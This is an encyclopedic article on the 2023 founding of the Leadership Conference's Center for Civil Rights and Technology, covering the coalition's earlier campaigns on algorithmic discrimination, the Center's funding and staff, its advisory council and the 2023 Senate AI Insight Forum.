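# The Founding of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology

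## The coalition and its technology work before the Center

The Center for Civil Rights and Technology is a research, education and advocacy program that presses for civil rights protections in US policy on artificial intelligence (AI), personal data and communications. The Leadership Conference Education Fund announced the Center on 7 September 2023. The Education Fund is the education and research arm of a coalition, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the two organizations now run the Center jointly.

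### The two organizations

Thirty groups founded the Leadership Conference in 1950 to lobby the federal government on behalf of the civil rights movement. It had more than 240 members by October 2025, according to its job notice *Sr. Director, Center* (2025). Members include the NAACP, the AFL-CIO, the League of Women Voters and the Sierra Club. To join, an organization must be national in scope, share the coalition's stated values and run a continuing civil rights program, according to the Leadership Conference's *The Coalition*.

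The Leadership Conference works out much of its policy in 11 task forces, which its *Task Forces* describes as the heart of the coalition. Members with expertise in an issue sit on its task force, and representatives of member groups co-chair it. At the start of each new Congress, the task forces draw up a list of legislative and oversight priorities. One task force covers media and telecommunications, including technology policy. On particular questions, the coalition often writes a letter to officials and collects signatures, so each organization decides for itself whether to sign. InfluenceWatch, a critical website that profiles advocacy groups, calls these letters the coalition's primary activity and says most signers are already members. If so, a long list of signatures is more a sign of agreement within the coalition than of outside support.

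The Education Fund, which dates from 1969, is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, while the Leadership Conference is a "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4). The difference matters mostly for lobbying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), a 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without limit and do some election campaigning, whereas a charity may lobby only a little and may not campaign at all. The IRS can judge what counts as "a little" case by case, based on the time and money a charity spends on influencing legislation, and warns that a charity that lobbies too much may lose its tax exemption. A charity can instead opt for a fixed spending limit, which rises with its size to a maximum of $1,000,000, under the rules in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. In practice,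 the Education Fund can publish research and host meetings freely, and the Leadership Conference can do the more extensive lobbying needed to get a bill through Congress.

### Algorithmic discrimination and disparate impact

Most of the coalition's technology campaigns concern algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system causes unjustified worse treatment, or worse results, for a legally protected group. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions can reproduce any bias in them.

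Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful, even without discriminatory intent, if it harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026).

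Enforcement agencies look for adverse impact by comparing groups' pass rates. In a hypothetical example, an employer runs 100 men and 100 women through an automated screening tool, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women pass. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, now in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), include a "four-fifths rule" under which agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In this example, 48 women would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8.

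The ratio shows a gap worth investigating. If the tool passed men and women at equal rates, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred with 100 people in each group. With ten in each group, six men and four women passing would give the same ratio of 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance, and the guidelines allow for this. The ratio does not prove illegal discrimination, let alone intent. The employer can still defend the tool with evidence that its scores relate to job performance, though under the guidelines employers should use the procedure with less adverse impact when two are about equally valid. A ratio above 0.8 does not clear an employer either, since a smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

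Federal support for enforcing the doctrine has since weakened considerably. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejected that reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), pointing out that the law forbids only *unjustified* impact and leaves employers free to use job-related tests. The disagreement is partly about whether employers, before anyone sues, respond to a low ratio by checking that the tool works or by adjusting results by race until the ratio looks safe. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) noted that the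 opinion did not change the statute or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC has nonetheless sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### The campaigns of 2014 to 2020

In the coalition's view, civil rights concerns were not on the national agenda for data policy in January 2014. The White House had begun a 90-day review of "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of information about people. On 27 February, the Leadership Conference and 13 other groups released *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. According to the Leadership Conference's press release, *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), national civil rights organizations had never before spoken publicly about what big data meant for disadvantaged groups.

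The 14 groups wanted clear limits and audits on surveillance tools that could profile people, and independent oversight, such as search warrants, of police access to data. They wanted individuals to control what companies collect, and to have a right to see and correct the records behind important decisions. The remaining principle, on automated decisions, came closest to the later AI debate. In it, the groups applied disparate impact reasoning to software. They said computerized decisions in employment, health, education and lending should be judged by their impact on real people, and warned that systems "blind to the preexisting disparities" between communities could easily reinforce those disparities.

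The White House report, published on 1 May, recommended that federal civil rights and consumer agencies build the technical expertise to spot discriminatory outcomes from data analysis. The coalition quoted this passage with approval in the Leadership Conference's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Privacy* (2014). EPIC, a privacy group outside the 14, also identified discrimination as a key concern of the report in *White House Publishes Report on "Big Data and Future of Privacy"* (2014). The timing suggests that the principles had some influence, but the review was already under way and other groups were lobbying it too. McKenzie (2014), in *Where the White House "Big Data" Report Falls Short*, recorded complaints that the recommendations lacked force and favored industry over consumers. That October the Leadership Conference co-hosted a Washington conference on the same theme,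 which Data & Society's *Data & Civil Rights* (2014) describes as the first in an annual series.

The coalition turned next to policing. Wade Henderson, then its president, had already written in a foreword to *Civil Rights Big Data Our Future* (2014) that one could call the subject a big data issue or a matter of criminal justice reform. In May 2015 civil rights, privacy and media groups jointly released principles for police body cameras, intended to make the cameras a means of public accountability and "not instruments of injustice". The Leadership Conference then worked with Upturn, a technology research group, to score the camera programs of 75 US cities on their civil rights safeguards. The two also published a report arguing that departments must carefully limit officers' review of footage. The scorecard gave residents specific grounds for criticizing their own department. It is harder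 to establish whether many departments changed their rules because of it. The Leadership Conference's undated web page *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* describes the campaign but names no city that did.

The same page covers the coalition's dealings with Facebook. In October 2017 the Leadership Conference joined other groups in a letter objecting to ads, pages and hateful content that stirred up hostility to Muslims, Black people, immigrants and LGBTQ people. Facebook committed to a civil rights audit in May 2018. Six months later the Leadership Conference and Color of Change, a racial justice group, wrote again to ask how the audit was going and to request a commitment to carry out its recommendations. The coalition was still commenting on the audit in July 2020, in a statement listed on the current *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* page. Of the four campaigns, this one drew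 the clearest response from its target, although agreeing to an audit did not commit Facebook to acting on it.

In July 2018, more than 100 organizations signed a statement on pretrial risk assessment tools. These programs use data to forecast whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Many jurisdictions were adopting them as part of efforts to end money bail, which requires defendants to pay for release. The signers urged jurisdictions to reconsider the tools and to prioritize transparency and accountability to the affected communities. The objection is that if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrests will rate that group as riskier, even if its calculations are correct. The coalition does not report that any jurisdiction dropped a tool in response.

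### The Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table

The Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table, a less visible group, was behind much of this activity. The Ford Foundation set it up in 2011 as a forum for organizations it funded, because few civil rights groups then had the expertise to respond to automated decisions about jobs, credit or policing. It started with four civil rights organizations and six media and technology groups and grew to more than 30. The Education Fund hosted and ran its monthly meetings in Washington. The Ford Foundation's *Lessons from the Table*, the fullest account of the group, describes the early work as mostly getting people to trust each other, with shared polling projects and a retreat in rural Maine.

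Members gradually formed working groups on subjects from facial recognition to census technology, and by 2018–2019 there were 13. The Table produced the big data principles, the body camera scorecard and the pretrial statement. This growth caused problems. Some members thought the group was taking on too much, the full meetings became less useful as the real discussion moved elsewhere, and grassroots organizations were frustrated by the emphasis on legal detail. Ford concluded that a table of this kind is good at producing joint principles, letters and reports, but that expecting one to run a whole campaign for policy reform is probably unrealistic.

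Ford also credits the Table with helping to persuade Google to ban ads for predatory payday loans and the Justice Department to require search warrants for "stingray" phone trackers. These are Ford's claims about a project it paid for, and some of the successes had several causes. Ford lists Facebook's action on discriminatory ad targeting among them, but also says that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took Facebook to the EEOC over job ads in September 2018, six months before the company announced that advertisers could no longer show ads only to people of a certain gender, race or age group. Ford also counts federal regulators' 2015 limit on the price of prison phone calls as a success, but an appeals court struck it down in June 2017.

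The Table continued after the Center was founded. The October 2025 job notice for a senior director at the Center lists coordinating with the Table's members as one of the duties.

### Summer 2023 and the AI Bill of Rights

By 2023 the coalition had a government text to work with. In October 2022 the White House science office had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five principles for automated systems:

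- Safe and Effective Systems: developers test a system before use and monitor it afterwards.
- Algorithmic Discrimination Protections: systems do not discriminate, and designers check for disparities.
- Data Privacy: people have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use their data.
- Notice and Explanation: people know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them.
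- Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback: people can, where appropriate, turn to a human being instead.

The blueprint had no legal force. When the Biden administration said in July 2023 that it was preparing an executive order on AI, the Leadership Conference and eight other organizations saw a chance to change that. In their *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order* of 3 August, they asked President Biden to make the five principles binding on every federal agency, contractor and grantee, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. Agencies would submit plans within 90 days and comply fully within a year. The discrimination principle would require independent impact assessments in plain language, and tests for disparities before and after a system went into use. The signers also argued that neither forthcoming guidance from the White House budget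 office nor the existing voluntary risk framework from the government's standards institute could substitute for a binding order.

Four of the nine signers (the Center for American Progress, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society and Public Knowledge) are not on the Leadership Conference's current member list, so this time the support did extend beyond the coalition. On 5 September, the Center for American Progress (2023) sent a second letter on its letterhead, with more than 60 signatories, including the Service Employees International Union and the American Federation of Teachers. It made nearly the same demands in shorter form.

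Business groups objected. The US Chamber of Commerce told Axios that binding requirements would be too burdensome, and hard to enforce without implementation guidance. Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president at the Chamber's technology center, said they "would not be helpful to U.S. competitiveness" and would contradict the White House's original assurance that the blueprint was not binding.

The last point is correct, because the White House had called the blueprint a voluntary "guide", as Axios noted again in its report on the September letter. But that does not settle whether the government should hold its own agencies to the guide. The objection about guidance is weaker, because the August signers had asked the budget office to write detailed instructions for each principle. The two sides were closer than they sounded on burden and competitiveness. The signers wanted binding rules partly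 because the federal government buys so much technology that its terms would shape the wider market, and a business lobby had reason to worry about that. The Education Fund announced the Center two days after the second letter, before Biden signed the order in October.

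## The September 2023 launch and the stated mission

### The announcement

The Leadership Conference Education Fund announced the Center in a press release on 7 September 2023. Its stated purpose was to secure a "fair, just, opportunity-rich, and rights-advancing future for all" as AI spreads. Nobody could measure progress toward that, but the Education Fund also promised four more concrete things "to start":

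- Advocacy: press policymakers to treat civil rights as a core issue when they write laws and regulations on AI and other emerging technologies.
- Public education: publish papers, policy positions and teaching materials, and support public discussion.
- An advisory board: form a group of civil rights organizations and subject experts to guide the Center.
- Convenings: hold meetings on civil rights and emerging technologies.

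The Education Fund wanted to bring advocates, labor, academics and technologists together with private companies while campaigning for legal limits on what companies do. These aims can conflict, since executives may stop attending meetings hosted by an organization that lobbies against them. The Education Fund did not explain how it would handle that conflict.

Maya Wiley, president and CEO of both organizations, called AI an "inflection point" in the struggle for a country that lives up to its ideals. She meant generative AI in particular, which produces text, images and other content. She warned that bad actors could use AI for disinformation, deepfakes and discrimination. The coalition's 2014 principles had dealt mainly with surveillance, personal data and automated decisions, rather than deceptive content such as disinformation and deepfakes. The popularity of ChatGPT, released in November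 2022, had given the coalition a new reason to expand work it was already doing.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the creation of the AI Bill of Rights at the White House, agreed to serve as senior advisor to Wiley. Nelson said that turning values into institutions, policies and practices is arguably harder than the technology, which people often think of as the hard part. The AI Bill of Rights, for example, was non-binding. Nelson also wanted civil society to lead the debate rather than ask to be included in it.

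The Education Fund did not announce a director, budget, staff size or funder, or name any bill that the Center would support or oppose. On an early web page, the Leadership Conference wrote that its researchers and policy experts would support Nelson, which suggests that the Center began largely with existing staff. An outsider could later check whether the Center had formed its advisory board or held its meetings, but the announcement gave no similar way to check its advocacy.

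### One center, two organizations

At the launch, the Education Fund presented itself as the sole founder and said the Center would build on the Leadership Conference's advocacy. A week later, Wiley blurred the distinction between the two organizations by telling CNN (2023) that the Leadership Conference had created the Center. By March 2025, the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025) was describing itself in a leaflet as "a joint project" of the two. The Leadership Conference uses the same words on the Center's current web page.

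The wording matters because only the Leadership Conference may lobby without limit. In a joint project, the Education Fund can pay for a report on biased hiring software, and the Leadership Conference can then use it to lobby Congress for a bill. The Education Fund could have done a lot of advocacy alone, since its lobbying limit covers attempts to influence legislation, not comments on agency regulations.

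The tax returns give some idea of how the two organizations divide the work. According to Siviq's *The Leadership Conference on CIVIL and Human Rights Inc*, a third-party copy of the coalition's 2024 return, the Leadership Conference has no employees. It shares the Education Fund's staff and offices, and in 2024 it paid the Education Fund $2,663,423 for shared costs, about 82% of its spending. The return also lists how much of each senior employee's pay the Leadership Conference covered. Compared with the Education Fund salaries in ProPublica's *Leadership Conference Education Fund Inc*, these amounts imply that the Leadership Conference covered 40% of the pay of the head of government affairs and 20% of Wiley's.

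The Leadership Conference paid none of the 2024 compensation of K.J. Bagchi, who headed the Center that year. The other 12 paid officers and senior staff on the Education Fund's 2024 list all had some of their pay reported on the Leadership Conference's return. The Education Fund, a charity, therefore seems to have paid Bagchi's full compensation, and any lobbying Bagchi did on its payroll would have counted toward its lobbying limit. Government affairs staff could still lobby on technology bills at the Leadership Conference's expense. In 2024, at least, the two organizations seem to have run their "joint project" more by dividing the work than by sharing a budget.

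It is unclear whether the Education Fund itself lobbied in the Center's first year. In its 2023 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, it answered yes to a question about whether it had either lobbied or opted for the fixed spending limit.

### Was it the first of its kind?

The Education Fund called the Center a "first of its kind" research and advocacy hub in the headline of its announcement, and the Center's web page still uses "one-of-its-kind". Other organizations were already working on civil rights and technology, so the description is wrong if it means that nobody else was. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology was founded in 2014 and published a major study of police face recognition in 2016. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a member of the coalition, already had a Digital Justice Initiative that worked on discriminatory uses of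 data.

The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank focused on Black communities, also had a technology policy program. In an undated notice, apparently from about 2020, the Joint Center named a new director for its work on AI, data privacy, ad targeting and broadband. Spencer Overton, the Joint Center's president at the time of the notice, joined the Education Fund's board in October 2023, a month after the Center's launch.

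A narrower claim is easier to defend. Georgetown's center is part of a university, the Lawyers' Committee is a legal organization, and the Joint Center focuses on one population. None coordinates a coalition as large as the Leadership Conference, so none could as easily turn a research finding into a common position for the civil rights movement. But the Education Fund already hosted a group that did this, the Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table.

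Compared with the Table, the Center had a public identity, a nationally known advisor and a plan for a formal advisory board. It also made a point of inviting companies to take part. Its advocacy, publications and meetings mostly continued work the coalition had been doing since 2014.

The Center's current agenda, which covers AI and privacy, industry accountability, and broadband access, is further evidence of continuity. The Education Fund did not mention broadband when it announced the Center, but broadband was already part of its Media and Technology Program, according to MacArthur Foundation's *The Leadership Conference Education Fund*. The Center seems to have absorbed much of that program. The claim that it is the only center of its kind has become harder to defend, since other organizations have similar aims. In October 2025, the Ford Foundation gave $400,000 to support the Center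 on Race and Digital Justice, which works on civil rights threats from digital systems, according to *Core support for the Center on Race and Digital Justice’s work*.

### The known money

Two foundations provided most of the identifiable funding for the coalition's technology work. The Ford Foundation paid for the Table through three successive two-year grants, the first recorded in its *Core support for the Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table*. The MacArthur Foundation paid for work on the AI Bill of Rights and then for the Media and Technology Program.

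| Funder | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | 2019 | $400,000 over two years | Core support for the Table |
| Ford Foundation | 2021 | $400,000 over two years | Core support for the Table |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2022 | $40,000 over seven months | A report and publicity on implementing the AI Bill of Rights |
| Ford Foundation | 2023 | $400,000 over two years | Core support for the Table |
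| MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $600,000 over three years | Flexible support for the Media and Technology Program |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $1,000,000 over one year | General operations |

None of these grant descriptions mentions the Center. Carnegie Corporation's *The Leadership Conference Education Fund* lists two later grants for voting rights work, made in December 2024 and September 2025, without giving amounts, and calls the second a final grant. Both partly concern AI and disinformation, but their descriptions don't mention the Center either. MacArthur's $600,000 is the most likely source of money for the Center, because the Media and Technology Program could spend it flexibly and the Education Fund reports the Center's costs under that program.

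The 2023 tax return of the Leadership Conference Education Fund is the only financial document known to link a sum to the Center's launch. It lists $990,743 for "media and tech programs, including the rollout" of the Center. That was about 6% of the Education Fund's program spending, well below the $4.35 million for census and data work. The launch itself cost at most that much, because the figure covers the whole program for a full year and the Center existed for less than four months of 2023. Spread evenly over their terms, the Ford and MacArthur grants would have provided about $400,000 a year. If the Table's costs fall under the same heading, the Education Fund had to find more than half of the program's budget elsewhere.

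The Education Fund opened the Center while its overall spending was falling, from $26.6 million in 2022 to $19.7 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. It still spent more than it took in each year, and its net assets fell from $62.7 million at the end of 2021 to $41.0 million at the end of 2024. Timing may explain part of these deficits. Charities often record a multi-year grant as income when they receive the commitment and spend it later, and the Education Fund had run surpluses of $16.2 million in 2020 and $11.3 million in 2021.

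### The Senate forum of 13 September

Six days after the launch, Wiley attended a private Senate meeting on AI with some of the best-known executives in technology. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted this "AI Insight Forum" with a fellow Democrat and two Republicans. It was the first of nine forums, which Schumer hoped would build agreement on legislation faster than ordinary committee hearings could. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators.

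Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman took part in the first AI Insight Forum, according to *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2023). More than half the guests were current or former leaders of technology companies. *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (Haddad, 2023) describes Wiley as "one of only four advocates" in the room.

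That number depends on who counts as an advocate. It is four if the count includes Wiley, Janet Murguía of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, and two union leaders, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers. The last three sat on the Leadership Conference's board in 2024, according to Siviq, so by that count the coalition supplied all four. A broader count would add critics of the industry such as Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, both of whom are on the guest list in CDIA's *Topics and Issues*.

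When Schumer asked whether government should help regulate AI, everyone raised a hand. Wiley told CNN the next morning that the show of hands left open what regulation meant and what it was for. Wiley described "a real power differential in the room" between companies focused on competition and guests focused on people. By Wiley's account, Musk dismissed concerns about the safety of self-driving cars and told the group to worry about the end of civilization. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, answered that AI, including self-driving cars, was already hurting people. Wiley also said that many guests who supported regulation in principle did not want the European Union's version.

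Wiley wanted more of the discussion to happen in public, and told CNN that encouraging public debate was a reason for creating the Center. Wiley still thanked the four senators for holding the forum.

Others were harsher. The day before the meeting, Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that many of the invited executives had publicly welcomed regulation while their lobbyists fought it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, joked that the guest list was for staffers who wanted pictures with AI celebrities. According to Axios (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to reporters that senators had to sit and listen without asking questions. She also called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Senator Josh Hawley called the event a giant cocktail party.

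Some senators found the forum useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who had expected little, told the press, "I learned a lot." Miller recorded that those present broadly agreed that AI posed serious risks but were split over whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing ones. The companies made no new commitments. Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open to the public, but the series remained private until it ended on 6 December. The hosts then left Senate committees to write the legislation.

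## The staff leadership and the advisory council

### Alondra Nelson

Alondra Nelson was the only expert the Education Fund named when it launched the Center. She was Wiley's senior advisor on civil rights and technology, probably part-time, and did not run the Center. She was also a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, according to the Leadership Conference's *Leadership Conference Education Fund Announces Its "Center for Civil Rights and Technology"* (2023). The Center for American Progress was also campaigning to make the AI Bill of Rights binding, so Nelson had ties to two of the organizations behind that effort.

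Nelson's standing in the field owed a lot to the AI Bill of Rights. She led the work on its five principles as acting director of the White House science office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an assistant director in the office, co-wrote the document, and Sorelle Friedler, another assistant director, also worked on it. Both computer scientists later joined the Center's advisory council.

### K.J. Bagchi

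The Center had no publicly named head for its first two months. On 6 November 2023, the Leadership Conference announced several executive appointments, including Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi as the Center's vice president.

Bagchi is a lawyer who had worked in policy for more than ten years. He was legislative counsel to Democratic Representative Mike Honda of California and led the Democratic National Committee's outreach to Asian Americans, Pacific Islanders and small businesses, according to LULAC's *Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi*. At Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, a civil rights group in the coalition, he re-established the technology and telecommunications program. While there, he pressed Congress and federal agencies for wider internet access and stronger consumer privacy, according to New America, a think tank. He then worked on privacy and the accountability of online platforms at New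 America's Open Technology Institute.

Bagchi's last job before the Center was vice president of technology policy at the Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a "center-left" technology industry coalition. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, formerly led Google's US public policy team. When the coalition launched in 2021, its partners included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Uber, according to The Washington Times (2021). In a reply to a critical report on technology lobbying, Chamber of Progress (2026) said its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions".

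A company without a vote can still influence a group by threatening to leave. Chamber of Progress often takes its partners' side. In September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission settled a lawsuit against Amazon, the group quoted Kovacevich calling the case a "misadventure". That doesn't show that Amazon dictated the position, because companies also tend to join groups that already agree with them.

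Chamber of Progress and the civil rights coalition want similar things on some issues, such as universal broadband and a federal privacy law. But Chamber of Progress wants that law to protect the advertising-funded internet. It also wants a new employment category for gig workers, which the AFL-CIO, a coalition member, is unlikely to welcome. Bagchi had worked for both sides that the Education Fund hoped to bring together.

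Bagchi's own policy views in the post are hard to separate from the Center's. His Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Koustubh (K.J) Bagchi*, lists no articles. The Center's *Snapshot* (2024), a briefing on civil rights, AI and privacy, credits Bagchi and five colleagues as staff without identifying who wrote what.

Bagchi's clearest statement under his own name was about broadband. In spring 2024, according to the Leadership Conference, he welcomed an amendment from three Democratic and three Republican senators, including J.D. Vance. It would have given $6 billion to the Affordable Connectivity Program, which helped low-income households pay for internet service. The Chamber of Progress also favored federal spending on broadband, so it is hard to tell from this position how Bagchi would have handled a conflict between the coalition and the industry.

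### Alejandra Montoya-Boyer and Frank Torres

On 24 September 2025, the Chamber of Progress announced that Bagchi was returning as vice president of US policy and government relations. The American Bazaar, in an article on a podcast interview with him about AI and civil liberties, wrote that he had joined the Chamber in early 2025. The Chamber's own announcement is more reliable, because the same article also called him the Center's vice president.

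Alejandra Montoya-Boyer succeeded him. The Leadership Conference does not appear to have published the date of the handover, but she held the post by 12 May 2026, when she spoke at the Center's annual convening with the Princeton scholar Ruha Benjamin (Hendrix, 2026, *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*). She may have moved up months earlier, since in October 2025 the Leadership Conference was advertising for a senior director of the Center, which had been her title. But the Center may instead have wanted a second senior director. His old staff page on the Leadership Conference's website, *Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi*, doesn't help date the change, because it still listed him as vice president in August 2026.

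Montoya-Boyer had been senior director since at least May 2024. That month, a few hours after Schumer's working group published its Senate roadmap for AI policy, she discussed it with Claudia Ruiz of UnidosUS on a podcast, *Prioritizing Civil Rights in US AI Policy* (2024).

She has more of a background in economic policy than Bagchi does. She had been director of policy at Prosperity Now, where she worked on taxes, homeownership and the racial wealth gap, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Alejandra Montoya-Boyer*. She had also worked at the Joint Center and for Ben Ray Luján when he was in the House. Luján, now a senator, was one of the sponsors of the broadband amendment that Bagchi welcomed. Her subjects at the Center include the economic effects of AI, immigration enforcement and mass surveillance.

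Frank Torres, the Center's senior policy advisor, also came from the industry. He spent nearly 20 years at Microsoft and retired in 2020 as director of public policy in its Office of Responsible AI. There he helped develop and apply the company's AI rules, according to Data & Society's *Frank Torres*. Earlier, he had pressed companies from outside through his work on privacy and consumer protection at Consumers Union.

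Torres was a fellow at the Center by February 2024 and senior policy advisor by May 2025, when he explained its Innovation Framework, a guide for companies, in Tech Policy Press' *Considering a New 'Civil Rights Approach to AI'* (2025). In *Data Privacy and AI Safeguards Are Essential to Protect Civil Rights*, Torres argued that protecting people's rights in the digital age is "real innovation", and that policymakers, companies and civil society can achieve it only by working together. This view is optimistic about companies' willingness to cooperate. Torres knows better than most how a large company makes these decisions, but Microsoft had set up an office for responsible AI, and companies without one may be harder to persuade.

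### Who sits on the advisory council

The Center announced its advisory council on 9 April 2024, seven months after the Education Fund promised one, according to the Leadership Conference's *Media & Resources*. In July 2026 the council had 14 members, whose biographies appear in the Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Advisory Council*.

| Background | Members | Worked in the Biden White House |
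|---|---|---|
| Heads of civil rights groups | Damon Hewitt, Janet Murguía, Lisa Rice, John C. Yang | None |
| Head of a teachers' union | Becky Pringle | None |
| Computer scientists | Sorelle Friedler, Seny Kamara, Karrie Karahalios, Deborah Raji, Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Friedler, Venkatasubramanian |
| Law scholars | Spencer Overton, Rashida Richardson | Richardson |
| Others | Alondra Nelson, Clarence Wardell III of the Gates Foundation | Nelson, Wardell |

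The membership seems to have changed little. On the day of the announcement, Axios named eight members and gave only the universities of the rest. Seven of the eight are still listed, and each university still matches a current member. The eighth, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, is no longer listed. The Leadership Conference has not given a reason, and nobody else from the AFL-CIO has taken her place. Pringle, who leads the National Education Association, is now the only union leader on the council. That is a gap for a center concerned with automated hiring, since the AFL-CIO represents workers across many industries and the National Education Association mostly represents teachers and other school staff.

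The council has close ties to the organization it advises. Rice sits on the Leadership Conference's board, and Murguía and Overton have held board seats in the two organizations. Nelson is Wiley's advisor. Yang runs AAJC, where Bagchi used to work, and Hewitt runs the Lawyers' Committee, another coalition member. These ties are useful because a proposal the members support already has backing from several major civil rights groups. The ties also make the council less likely to criticize the Center than a group of outsiders would be.

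Five of the 14 members worked in the Biden White House, four of them in its science office. Murguía, Overton and Yang served in earlier Democratic administrations, and none of the biographies lists a job in a Republican one. In April 2024, the Center could therefore consult people who had recently helped write federal AI policy and knew the officials carrying it out. Those connections lost much of their value when President Trump took office in January 2025.

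Two members work for companies, though neither company is a leading AI developer. Richardson is on leave from Northeastern University to serve as senior counsel for AI at Mastercard, and Kamara heads research at the database company MongoDB. Rice has advised the financial industry through consumer councils at JPMorgan Chase and the Mortgage Bankers Association, according to the Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Convening*. The Education Fund never promised technology companies seats on the council.

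### What the members know

Deborah Raji, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to audit AI systems. In one common kind of audit, the auditor runs a system on cases where the right answer is known, then compares its error rates for different groups. A buyer who sees only the overall accuracy can miss large differences between groups. Suppose a face recognition program makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs, for an accuracy of 95%. If it makes 18 of those mistakes on 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and the other 32 on 100 photographs of darker-skinned people, its error rates are 2% for the first group and 32% for the second.

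Raji worked with the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that exposes bias in AI products already on the market, and with Google's Ethical AI team. As a fellow at Mozilla, she helped develop and classify tools for auditors in the Open Source Audit Tooling project. The coalition needs work like this for its demand for mandatory testing to succeed, because a legal duty to test does little if agencies and companies lack reliable methods or if auditors cannot get access to the system.

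Karahalios also works on auditing, with a focus on social media. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian study algorithmic fairness more generally, and Friedler co-founded the main academic conference on the subject.

Overton, a professor at George Washington University Law School, studies race and democracy. He wrote *State Power to Regulate Social Media Companies to Prevent Voter Suppression* and a later paper on racial harms to democracy from AI. A familiar form of voter suppression is sending Black voters a false election date or polling place. Generative AI makes it cheaper to produce many versions of these messages, and a cloned voice can make them more convincing.

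Overton has testified to Congress four times on online disinformation and deepfakes. In March 2023 he appeared at a House hearing entitled "Preserving Free Speech and Reining in Big Tech Censorship", according to the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies' *Joint Center President Testifies to Congress*. The Republicans who called the hearing worried that platforms were removing too much speech, which is the main objection to research like Overton's on the damage false content does when it stays up. Rules against deceptive election messages have to address both concerns, because a platform that fears penalties may also remove lawful political speech.

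The civil rights leaders know more about bringing cases. At the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Hewitt worked on a lawsuit over Louisiana's grants for rebuilding homes after Hurricane Katrina. The grant formula relied partly on a house's value before the storm. Homes in Black neighborhoods were often worth less than similar homes elsewhere, so their owners could receive less for the same repairs. The case helped bring homeowners nearly $500 million in new relief. The formula was simple arithmetic, but the lawsuit challenged it with the same disparate impact argument that the coalition now makes about AI. Rice has written about a similar problem in credit scoring.

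### What the council does

The Leadership Conference has published very little about how the council works. Its public description does not cover how long members serve, how they are chosen, how often they meet, whether they are paid, or whether the Center has to consult them before taking a position. The Education Fund originally said that the council would "advise and guide" the Center. In its 2025 leaflet, the Center described its work as "informed by" the council, a weaker phrase that could describe either frequent or occasional involvement.

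The Center's publications do not make the council's role much clearer. In its September 2024 briefing, the Center thanked Michelle Richardson for gathering feedback from civil society and Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change for his input. Neither is on the council, though members may still have commented on the draft. Some members also help the Center outside the council. Rice, for example, spoke at the Center's first conference in February 2024, two months before the council existed.

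## The early priorities and what became of them

The Center held its first conference, "Regulatory Code: AI, Civil Rights, and the Future of Our Democracy", in Washington on 13 February 2024. The program on the Leadership Conference's website lists sessions on elections, work and AI regulation. Representative Yvette Clarke, Charlotte Burrows of the EEOC and Alvaro Bedoya of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave keynotes. The EEOC and the FTC could both apply existing law to AI without waiting for Congress.

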